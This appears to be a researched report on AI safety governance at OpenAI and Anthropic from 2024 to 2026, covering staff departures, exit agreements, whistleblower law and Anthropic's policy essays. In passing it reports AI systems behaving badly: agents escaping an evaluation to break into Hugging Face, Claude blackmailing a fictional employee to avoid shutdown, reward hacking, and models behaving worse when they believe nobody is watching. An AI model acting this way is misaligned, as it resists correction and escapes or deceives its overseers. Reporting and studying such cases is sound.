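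In May 2024 the company also set up a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to the board. Altman was one of its first members, but he had left by September, when Zico Kolter became chair. Five of the original members were senior staff, and only two of them still had the same or similar jobs at OpenAI by April 2025, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. More recently the OpenAI Foundation named Paul Christiano, founder of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, to the committee.

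Responsibility for catastrophic risk now lay mostly with the Preparedness team, which OpenAI had created in late 2023 to test models for dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework. The team had existed alongside Superalignment but did a different job. Testing whether a model can help build a weapon doesn't show how to make a much smarter model do what people want.

Preparedness has had three heads, none of whom held the post for a full year. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led it until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, then stepped down in early 2025 to become what he called "an intern" on a team building healthcare applications. OpenAI announced neither change. It told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that the Safety Advisory Group, under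 Sandhini Agarwal, had taken charge of governance.

The post seems to have been vacant for most of a year. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised it at $555,000 a year plus equity, and Altman warned applicants that it would be "a stressful job" (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026 he hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. Scandinaro wrote of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" when he accepted, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. In the disputed reorganisation of July 2026, he moved to work on recursive self-improvement.

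The company's wider safety organisation changed leaders too. Lilian Weng, who ran safety systems, left in November 2024. Her successor, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026, and Saachi Jain replaced him. OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024.

In February 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Mission Alignment group, which The Next Web described as Superalignment's successor. The group's work was different from Superalignment's, despite the similar name. OpenAI had formed it in September 2024 to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. It had seven members, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". He had left OpenAI by August. Mission Alignment often appears on lists of the safety teams that OpenAI has closed, but closing it did not reduce the company's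 technical research on controlling AI by much, if at all.

No team with Superalignment's task and prominence replaced it, which is the better evidence of a change in priorities. When the New Yorker's reporters asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Altman told them OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

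### Whether a resignation is evidence

Days after the team's end, Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024), published on the legal site Lawfare, that the resignations should themselves alarm people. He reasoned that someone who believes AI could kill everyone, and wants to prevent it, could hardly find a better job than one at OpenAI, which had the best models to study, plenty of money and talented colleagues. An employee there would also be among the first to see a dangerous system and could warn others. Salib concluded that people with that belief would leave only if the company had clearly stopped supporting their work.

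Salib found it implausible that OpenAI had discovered its systems would never be dangerous, and that Leike and Sutskever were trying to stay relevant as heads of an obsolete department. Both could have had equally prestigious jobs making AI more capable. Leike had helped invent the training method behind chatbots, and Sutskever was one of the creators of GPT-2. Salib also considered that people inside OpenAI might disagree in good faith about the danger, but he thought it was still reckless to close the team within a year while its own experts remained worried.

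Salib treats a resignation as evidence because it involves a sacrifice, so the strength of his argument depends on how much the person gives up. Leike gave up less than Salib supposed. He went to Anthropic, as Fortune (2025) noted, where he could study frontier models and work on the same problem. Schulman also went to Anthropic, then left within about six months for Thinking Machines Labs, Murati's new company, which Weng joined as well. Researchers with their skills can change employers without abandoning their cause. Leike's move is therefore good evidence that he thought he could do more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, which is a weaker claim than Salib's claim that OpenAI had given up on safety.

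Sutskever's exit reveals even less about how OpenAI was treating safety research in the spring of 2024. He had tried and failed to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, which would end most people's careers at a company whatever they thought about extinction. When he left, he praised OpenAI's prospects of building safe AGI. He may have been just being polite, since the New Yorker later obtained memos in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying.

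Salib's reasoning also has to apply to people who stayed. By Kokotajlo's count, some 16 AGI safety researchers were still at OpenAI that August, and presumably many of them feared the same disaster. If the departures are evidence that the company had abandoned safety, these researchers' decision to stay is some evidence against that, unless money or habit kept them there. Scandinaro even left Anthropic for OpenAI. Other staff were leaving too, and The Next Web cites a count of twelve executives who had left OpenAI in 2026 by August. Salib did not compare turnover among safety researchers with turnover in the rest of the company, so it is hard to know how unusual the exits were.

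He argued more persuasively against the idea that the warnings were marketing. Companies do not normally advertise by telling customers that the product may kill them and their families, he wrote, and makers of cigarettes and opioids concealed their products' dangers. The comparison is imperfect, because a cancer warning doesn't make a cigarette sound better, whereas a warning that an AI system could overpower humanity implies that the system would be extremely capable. But OpenAI did not need to promise a fifth of its computing power just to get publicity, and critics could later hold it to that figure.

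A shortage of computing power would also explain why someone who feared catastrophe might leave the supposedly ideal job. Leike said that his team could not get the computing power it needed, and five of Kahn's sources said the same. Their testimony is stronger evidence about OpenAI's priorities than the resignation alone.

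## What staff may say: exit agreements, the Right to Warn letter and the 2026 dismissals

Some of the people who told Fortune that the Superalignment team never got its computing power stayed anonymous because they feared losing their shares. Their fear was reasonable, because until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and its documents allowed it to cancel the shares of those who refused.

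### The exit agreements

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, which "vests", or is earned, in stages. Employees normally keep vested equity after they leave. OpenAI was a private company, so staff could usually sell their equity only when the company arranged a sale to investors.

Kelsey Piper revealed OpenAI's exit terms in Vox on 17 May 2024, the day Jan Leike explained his resignation. Departing employees received a contract that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to say that the contract existed. If they refused to sign or later broke the terms, they could lose all their vested equity. Five days later Piper published internal documents that gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release or forfeit the equity. The documents also let the company bar people from share sales, which would leave them with equity they could not sell.

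Because of the secrecy clause, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing was content or had signed the exit agreement. So the silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is poor evidence that they thought the company was careful.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement when he left in April 2024. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts his equity at nearly $2 million, and he said it made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He was giving up the money to stay free to criticise OpenAI, with no assurance that the company would relent. That makes his refusal a much more costly signal than resigning and taking a similar job elsewhere. OpenAI eventually changed its terms and let him keep the equity.

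Sam Altman responded the day after the first Vox article. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. The threat of losing equity can still keep people quiet, even if the company never acts on it. Altman also wrote that the clause should not have been in any document and that he was embarrassed not to have known about it. Piper then published papers that included incorporation documents from April 2023, which Altman had signed and which gave the company the power to cancel equity. His signature does not prove that he had read the clause.

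On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It released them from their non-disparagement terms, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them, and dropped the terms from its standard exit papers. Former employees still had to keep confidential information secret.

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had made a separate complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements made staff seek the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and waive their right to the rewards that regulators pay whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected such disclosures and that it had already changed its exit process.

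That July, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had also included non-disparagement terms and had been unclear about whether people could disclose them. He said the company would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns, and Anthropic later wrote that promise into its safety policy.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's reversal, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). VentureBeat counted eleven current or former OpenAI staff among them. The other two were a former Google DeepMind researcher and a current one who had previously worked at Anthropic. Kokotajlo signed under his own name, but six of the OpenAI signatories signed anonymously, including all four current employees. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart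 Russell, three of the field's best-known scientists, endorsed the letter, according to SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024).

The letter listed risks from deeper inequality to human extinction, and asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
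2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff take their concerns to those bodies or to the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

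The fourth principle was the most demanding for the companies, because it would excuse a breach of confidentiality. The signatories limited it by accepting that staff should first try an adequate anonymous process, once one existed.

The Right to Warn signatories wanted promises from companies because they thought the law did not help them. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the dangers that worried them were not yet regulated. An employee who learns that a company is dumping toxic waste can report a crime, but in June 2024 an employee who thought a new model might help someone make a pathogen usually could not, because no US law required the company to test for that ability or to hold the model back. Confidentiality agreements also prevented staff from warning anyone except the company they were worried about.

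OpenAI told The New York Times that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff and its new Safety and Security Committee, but did not address the fourth principle. Google declined to comment.

OpenAI had conceded most of the first principle before the letter appeared. In October 2024 it published its internal policy on raising concerns, which moved it some way towards the second, but the company runs the hotline itself and the signatories wanted an independent channel.

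### Limits on research

People who stay at a lab face a different constraint, because the company reviews what they publish. Miles Brundage, who helped explain the GPT-2 decision in 2019, gave this as one of his reasons for leaving OpenAI in October 2024. By then he was senior adviser for AGI readiness, and his team advised the company on whether it and the world were prepared for much more capable AI.

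Brundage wrote on his website that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the subjects he cared about. He accepted that companies may reasonably restrict publication, and had helped write OpenAI's rules, but said the restrictions had become too much for him. He also wanted to work on problems that affect the whole industry and to be more independent, since it is hard to be impartial about an organisation while working for it. He thought that neither OpenAI, nor any other frontier lab, nor the world was ready for AGI, and did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

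OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its members elsewhere in the company. It said it fully supported Brundage's decision to leave and expected his work to have a wider effect from outside, and it offered him funding and early access to models. He had not decided whether to accept, because the help could compromise his independence or appear to. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) presented the news as part of a run of exits that began that spring. Brundage's account is milder than Leike's. He did not accuse OpenAI of suppressing a particular finding, and his complaint is better evidence of how slow and cautious review had become.

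The part of his team that studied the economic effects of AI moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, such as job losses, and that at least two members of the group had left. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the group was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate.

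OpenAI said the group did rigorous work that covered disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff after Cunningham's departure that the company should still talk about hard subjects. But he argued that because OpenAI also puts AI into the world, people expect it to take responsibility for the results and work on solutions. A company could sincerely hold that view and still publish fewer unwelcome findings, since it can postpone any paper about a problem until it has an answer. The dispute was about jobs rather than mass deaths, but it resembles Kokotajlo's complaint about lobbyists' influence over OpenAI's research on AGI risk.

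### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly fills the gap that the letter described. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a danger, and from using contracts that prevent such reports. The protection also depends on what the employees report and whom they tell.

The law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring people. A member of a red team should qualify. An economist or a salesperson probably would not, even with good evidence. The law does not cover contractors.

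The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53, for instance by making a misleading statement about such a risk. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk means more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues mention only the first condition, which they criticise as too narrow. The second condition may often be more useful, because an employee can compare a published safety framework with what the company did without estimating how many people might die.

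| Whom a covered employee tells | Does SB 53 protect the disclosure? |
|---|---|
| A manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem | Yes |
| California's attorney general, or a federal authority | Yes |
| An outside evaluator, such as METR | No |
| A journalist, or the public in a post online | No |

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass those reports to their officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This rule matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation.

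Sayidali and colleagues give an example of how hard such cases are to judge. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, an accusation she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and other staff considering speaking up may decide not to risk it.

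Federal law offers less protection. It covers government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken a law, but it generally covers private-sector staff only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would apply the broader test to staff at AI companies. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Both proposals were still pending that August.

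Sayidali and colleagues apply the current rules to the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation. They write that it is unclear whether federal law would have protected an employee who saw the danger beforehand and told a federal agency. SB 53 might have, if the employee could reasonably argue that the escape threatened catastrophic harm, but that would have been difficult for a break-in that ultimately killed nobody.

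SB 53 does not protect a safety researcher who posts on social media that AI may kill everyone. Labour law protects some of employees' public complaints about their working conditions, but it was not written for warnings about extinction. The EU's whistleblower directive does protect some public disclosures, for instance when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent, but only if they concern breaches of EU law. For most public warnings, lab employees therefore depend on their employer's tolerance.

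### Three dismissals in October 2026

By 1 October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed three employees who had posted their concerns publicly in September, when the company seemed to tolerate a good deal of criticism. They posted after Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, while staff at several labs were sharing their own fears. Mikita Balesni, an OpenAI safety researcher, put the chance that AI will kill all humans above 10%. His colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Jasmine Wang, who helped lead the company's work on safety cases, wrote that it was hard to overstate the danger of rushing towards recursive self-improvement. The Straits Times collected the posts in *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

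OpenAI said that day that an investigation had confirmed the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It also said it had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The company did not name the researchers, but The Wall Street Journal did, and reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026).

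A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Their accounts differ, which suggests that OpenAI may have dismissed them for different reasons.

Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Korbak and colleagues say he tried to follow OpenAI's policies while the company was still working out its rules for the investigation.

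Balesni had been trying to get several companies to agree to keep their models "monitorable". Safety staff often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, and some ways of building models would make that reasoning unreadable or remove it. The letter says he discussed this work with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them with outsiders.

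Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. Messages from both accounts appeared together in her inbox. She said she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

All three also denied being the source for an article in The Information about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make the model harder to monitor. They mentioned rumours about a shared "board-level memo" and said nobody at OpenAI had ever asked them about one.

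On 9 October OpenAI responded that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had disclosed. The company said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). The company praised their willingness to challenge ideas. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no more specific reason.

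OpenAI's statements also leave METR's role unclear. The Straits Times reported on 2 October that the alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. But *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company, when asked, did not connect the firings to communication with METR or to the Hugging Face incident. By 9 October OpenAI had not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it or which policies they broke. Outsiders cannot test the company's claim without these details, though an employer may have good legal reasons not to publish them about former staff.

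Both sides may well be describing the events honestly. If the rules were changing during the investigation, Korbak could have shared something that he thought was part of his job and that OpenAI thought was forbidden. Many of the three's colleagues had voiced similar fears that month, and OpenAI is not known to have fired them for it, which weakens the theory that it fired the three for their public warnings. Two of the three worked unusually closely with outsiders, which fits both OpenAI's account and Balesni's belief that the company put its near-term interests ahead of safety.

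SB 53 probably would not protect Korbak if OpenAI fired him for what he told METR, because it does not list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected reports. Balesni's conversations with executives are closer to what it protects, if he was reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law.

In their letter, the three were mainly concerned about the effect on people still at OpenAI. If conduct that was normal in September could end a career in October, they wrote, everyone was "left guessing where the line is". They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to avoid making its models any harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and agreed that the whole industry, including OpenAI, needed to commit to keeping models monitorable.

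Fear of dismissal also makes the warnings that staff still give more credible, because someone who did not mean them would have kept quiet. But there will be fewer warnings, and outsiders will again be able to infer little from silence about what staff believe, as was the case under the old exit agreements.

### When secrecy is justified

OpenAI had fired researchers over confidential information before. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that in April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning, for alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner later told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that he had shared a document about safety with three outside researchers after removing what he considered sensitive. Two years later, Balesni also decided for himself which details were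 safe to share. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI objected to a line in the document about when the company expected to build AGI. He had also sent the board a memo criticising the company's security, and believed this was a large part of why he was fired. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

A lab has good reasons not to leave that decision to each employee. Details of how a model works could help a rival or a hostile government copy it, and a description of a weak safeguard could help someone get past it. The results of a biological test may be dangerous to publish. Staff may write less frankly about a model's faults if they expect their drafts to appear in the press. Leaks can even set back safety work. Korbak and colleagues say the article about Astra undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits.

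William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Right to Warn letter, distinguishes trade secrets from confidential information in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. Trade secrets would let another organisation copy a system. Confidential information is a much larger category that covers anything about the company that is not public, including internal discussions and facts about safety systems that give the company no competitive advantage. A lab can therefore protect its methods and still let staff say that they think a safeguard has failed.

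The case for disclosure is strongest for such information. Safety staff may be the only people who know that a test went badly, and the managers who receive their report may also be responsible for releasing the model on time. If the company alone decides what counts as confidential, it can apply that label to evidence against itself. Saunders therefore wants a process in which staff don't have to trust the company to handle concerns alone.

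An independent evaluator that sees confidential material but keeps trade secrets out of its reports could meet much of the need on both sides. OpenAI chose that arrangement when it brought in METR, and on 12 September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The arrangement can work only if staff know what they may tell the evaluator, and Korbak says he lost his job over that question.

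## Anthropic's public essays and the charge of fear-mongering, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's founders, many of whom came from OpenAI, have always built AI while saying that it might be catastrophic. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues explain why in *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses to train its model. They call the company "a calculated bet", reasoning that someone will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does, so people who worry about safety should be among the leaders.

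Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well, and that research on the problem needed the largest models. Some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. If such models turned out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them could produce convincing evidence. Frontier models are expensive, which is why Anthropic's constitution describes commercial success as central to its mission.

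Anthropic also planned for the possibility that AI safety is essentially unsolvable, in which case its job would be to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm". So public warnings were part of the company's strategy before it had many products to sell.

The bet succeeds only if rivals would have moved about as fast without Anthropic and Anthropic is more careful than whoever would have taken its place. Outsiders can't easily check either condition. The argument would also suit a company that only wanted money, since its conclusion is that the company should build and sell frontier models.

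Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The journalist Derek Thompson told Jack Clark that American law doesn't let private companies build nuclear weapons, and asked why they should build AI. Clark answered that AI is like a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once, and that society has to decide how to govern such factories. If Clark is right, Anthropic needs regulation to make its own position defensible, but regulation is the subject on which its critics distrust it most.

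### Clark's speech and the White House's answer

In October 2025 Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom and turns on the light. The shapes are usually clothes on a chair, but Clark said that this time they are "true creatures", and that AI is "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

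Clark's evidence was more modest than his imagery. He said Claude Sonnet 4.5, then Anthropic's latest model, showed more signs of recognising its own situation than earlier models had. AI tools were also writing useful parts of the software that would train their successors, though Clark said this was not yet self-improving AI. He recalled a 2016 OpenAI experiment in which a program playing a boat-racing game never finished the race. It drove in circles and repeatedly set its boat on fire because that earned more points. Clark thought developers still had the same problem of rewarding one thing and wanting another. He said his worry did not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

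He called himself both "deeply afraid" and an optimist. He wanted AI companies to tell more people about their fears, listen to the answers and publish more data. He also remarked that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", which a hostile reader could take for a plan to frighten people into regulation. But he asked the public to demand disclosures about jobs, mental health and misaligned systems, which are hard to use against a competitor.

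David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI, replied on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also reports his claim that the company was mainly to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that the frustration had been building for months.

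Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, The Decoder reported in *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The investor Reid Hoffman defended the company, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025).

A week after Sacks's post, Amodei published a mostly reassuring statement on the company's website, citing a $200 million defence agreement, praise for the president's AI plan and the company's refusal to sell to firms under Chinese control. On regulation, he said Anthropic had always preferred one federal standard but could not wait for Congress. The company had opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. It then supported California's SB 53, which he said exempts companies with less than $500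 million in yearly revenue. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.

Amodei also wrote that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, so hurting them would make no sense. That is a good answer for startups that build products on Claude, but it doesn't cover startups that train competing models, since Anthropic might be happy to see those startups struggle.

### *The Adolescence of Technology*

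Amodei made his case at length in January 2026. The essay ran to 38 pages, and Anthropic gave it to a news outlet before publication, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) disclosed. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world around 2027 and think ten times as fast as everyone else. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks that AI could amount to one within a few years. A national security adviser would worry about five things:

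1. The country might have hostile goals of its own.
2. Terrorists or disturbed individuals might hire its people to cause mass destruction.
3. A dictator or a company might use it to seize power.
4. It might put huge numbers of people out of work and concentrate wealth, even if it stayed peaceful.
5. It might change the world so quickly that other, unforeseen harms followed.

The first risk Amodei discusses is loss of control, which he calls "autonomy risks". He rejects both the view that AI systems will simply do as their makers ask and the argument that training will inevitably make them seek power. According to that argument, power helps with almost any task, so a model that learns many tasks will learn to acquire power. Amodei thinks this is plausible but doesn't prove that models will seek power. In his experience, AI systems are much messier than the argument implies, and pick up many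 humanlike characters from their training text.

The mess also worries him, because training produces strange behaviour for many reasons, and some of it could become persistent and destructive as models improve. A model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or conclude that humans deserve extinction for the way they treat animals. He considers such an outcome a real risk, though not inevitable or probable from first principles.

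He supports this with Anthropic's own experiments. In one, researchers told Claude it was about to be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employee in charge. In another, they told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. It cheated, then misbehaved in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a "bad person". The researchers fixed this by telling it that cheating was allowed during training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could also recognise some safety tests. When researchers altered a test model's internal workings to make it "believe" that nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse. This makes safety tests before release, including Anthropic's, less reassuring.

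Amodei argues that people with the skill to make a plague rarely want to, and that AI could give that skill to people who do. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already double or triple the chance of success in some relevant areas. The company therefore runs classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous biological answers, which account for nearly 5% of the cost of running some models. This recurring expense is better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than the essay.

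Amodei uses "doomerism" to mean the belief that disaster is certain and, more broadly, a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risk. He says that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people became the loudest and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. In his account, the backlash turned AI safety into a partisan issue.

He argues that companies should train models to have a stable, decent character, study their internal workings, monitor them in use and publish what goes wrong. Governments should begin with transparency laws and add stricter ones if the evidence gets stronger. He also wants laws requiring gene-synthesis companies to screen their orders, limits on governments' use of AI against their own citizens, and higher taxes on the fortunes that AI creates.

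He does not want to stop developing the technology. Slowing it substantially is "fundamentally untenable", he writes, because other companies would continue if one stopped, and authoritarian states would continue if every company in the democracies did. The one way he sees to gain some time is for democracies to deny China advanced chips, which would give them a lead of a few years. They could then use part of that lead to proceed carefully.

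### From disclosure to permission

In January, Amodei wrote that much stronger action would need stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". By June, he thought that evidence existed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues for regulation and writes that "now the risks are clearly here". His main evidence is the ability of Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find security flaws.

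He compares frontier models to aircraft and argues that a qualified third party should have to test every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyber attack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. He says the government should be able to block a model that fails, or reverse its release. He writes that stricter rules may be necessary if AI later comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

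Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published with the essay, is more tentative about that power to block releases. It lists several options and says that governments could start with a lighter approach. Under one option, the agency could act only by going to court. Under another, it would need a specific violation, such as a missing report or an outside evaluation that found a significant danger, and could not rely on its own assessment of the risk. These limits guard against political abuse, which Anthropic has reason to fear, but they also make it less likely that a government could stop a Claude release quickly.

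Even so, the proposal went well beyond the administration's policy. Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary scheme for companies to submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release, as the law firm King & Spalding explains.

### A sales pitch, or too mild

Many journalists read the January essay as promotion. Fortune (2026) called it both "a novella-length marketing message" and "an impassioned prophecy", and explained that Anthropic's caution appeals to business customers because the work that keeps a model from doing catastrophic things also makes it more reliable and easier to control. Quartz described the timing as "marketing-grade" because Anthropic updated one of Claude's features the same day. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) praised Amodei's solutions but doubted that people should defer to the leaders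 of AI companies.

The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion seventeen days after Amodei's essay appeared. An investment of that size takes time to arrange, so Amodei very probably knew about it when he published, though that doesn't show he wrote the essay to help raise the money. A product update is weaker evidence of a commercial motive, because AI companies release updates constantly.

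Amodei imagines AI and related companies earning about $3 trillion a year and being worth about $30 trillion. According to a footnote, the world pays about $60 trillion a year for labour, so a company that sold AI labour at a fifth of the human price and had a quarter of the market would earn 0.2 × 0.25 × $60 trillion = $3 trillion. Amodei is warning that such wealth could break democracy, but the warning is hard to separate from a pitch because an investor could read the same footnote as a reason to buy shares.

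Other passages would be odd in a sales pitch. Amodei ranks AI companies among the actors most likely to abuse the technology, and says they could "brainwash" their users. He calls for progressive taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies. He also writes that people advised Anthropic to stop criticising government policy, and that its valuation rose more than sixfold in the year it ignored them. He offers this as encouragement, but it also suggests that candour did the company little financial harm, which makes his warnings weaker evidence that he is sincere.

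People who fear AI more than Amodei does made the opposite complaint. They said that "autonomy risks" is a mild name for AI taking over and killing everyone, and that calling worried people quasi-religious dismisses them without answering their arguments. They also objected that the AI geniuses he imagines seem to stay at genius level, when a country of them would presumably start building something smarter. They found his remedies far too small for the danger he describes. He warns that humanity may not survive, then proposes "a slight moderation" in the pace, which seemed to them to rule out the obvious response in advance.

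The critics' most technical objection concerns power-seeking. Amodei writes that the pessimists assume an AI system with a single narrow goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years, replied that the number of goals makes no difference, because power would also be useful to a system with a hundred goals. He and others use single-goal examples because they are easier to explain. This is a fair correction, and Amodei names nobody who holds the view he attacks. But the two sides still disagree about whether the messy, humanlike motives of today's models will survive as models become much more capable. Amodei expects evidence from current models to remain useful, while his critics expect the messiness to disappear as models get better at pursuing their goals, whatever those are.

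The complaint about slowing down is stronger. Amodei's claim that authoritarian states would never stop is a political forecast, which he supports mainly by citing the technology's value and the lack of any enforcement mechanism. He doesn't discuss how to create one. The forecast is also convenient for Anthropic, whose founding argument fails if a general halt is possible.

### Whom the rules would bind

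If Anthropic were pursuing regulatory capture to burden smaller rivals, the rules it supports should burden those rivals more than they burden Anthropic.

SB 53 and the June framework both set thresholds for the amount of computing used to train a model, measured in basic arithmetic operations, and for the size of the developer. SB 53 starts at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and keeps its main duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. Amodei overstated the exemption when he wrote in January that the law does not apply "at all" to companies below that figure. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold must still publish some information, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

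The June framework sets its threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in the other set of rules. It would apply only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The table applies both sets of rules to Anthropic and four invented companies.

| Company | SB 53 | Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
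| Anthropic | full duties | full duties |
| Startup that builds an app on another company's model | none | none |
| Startup with $50 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending; trains a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations | lighter duties | none |
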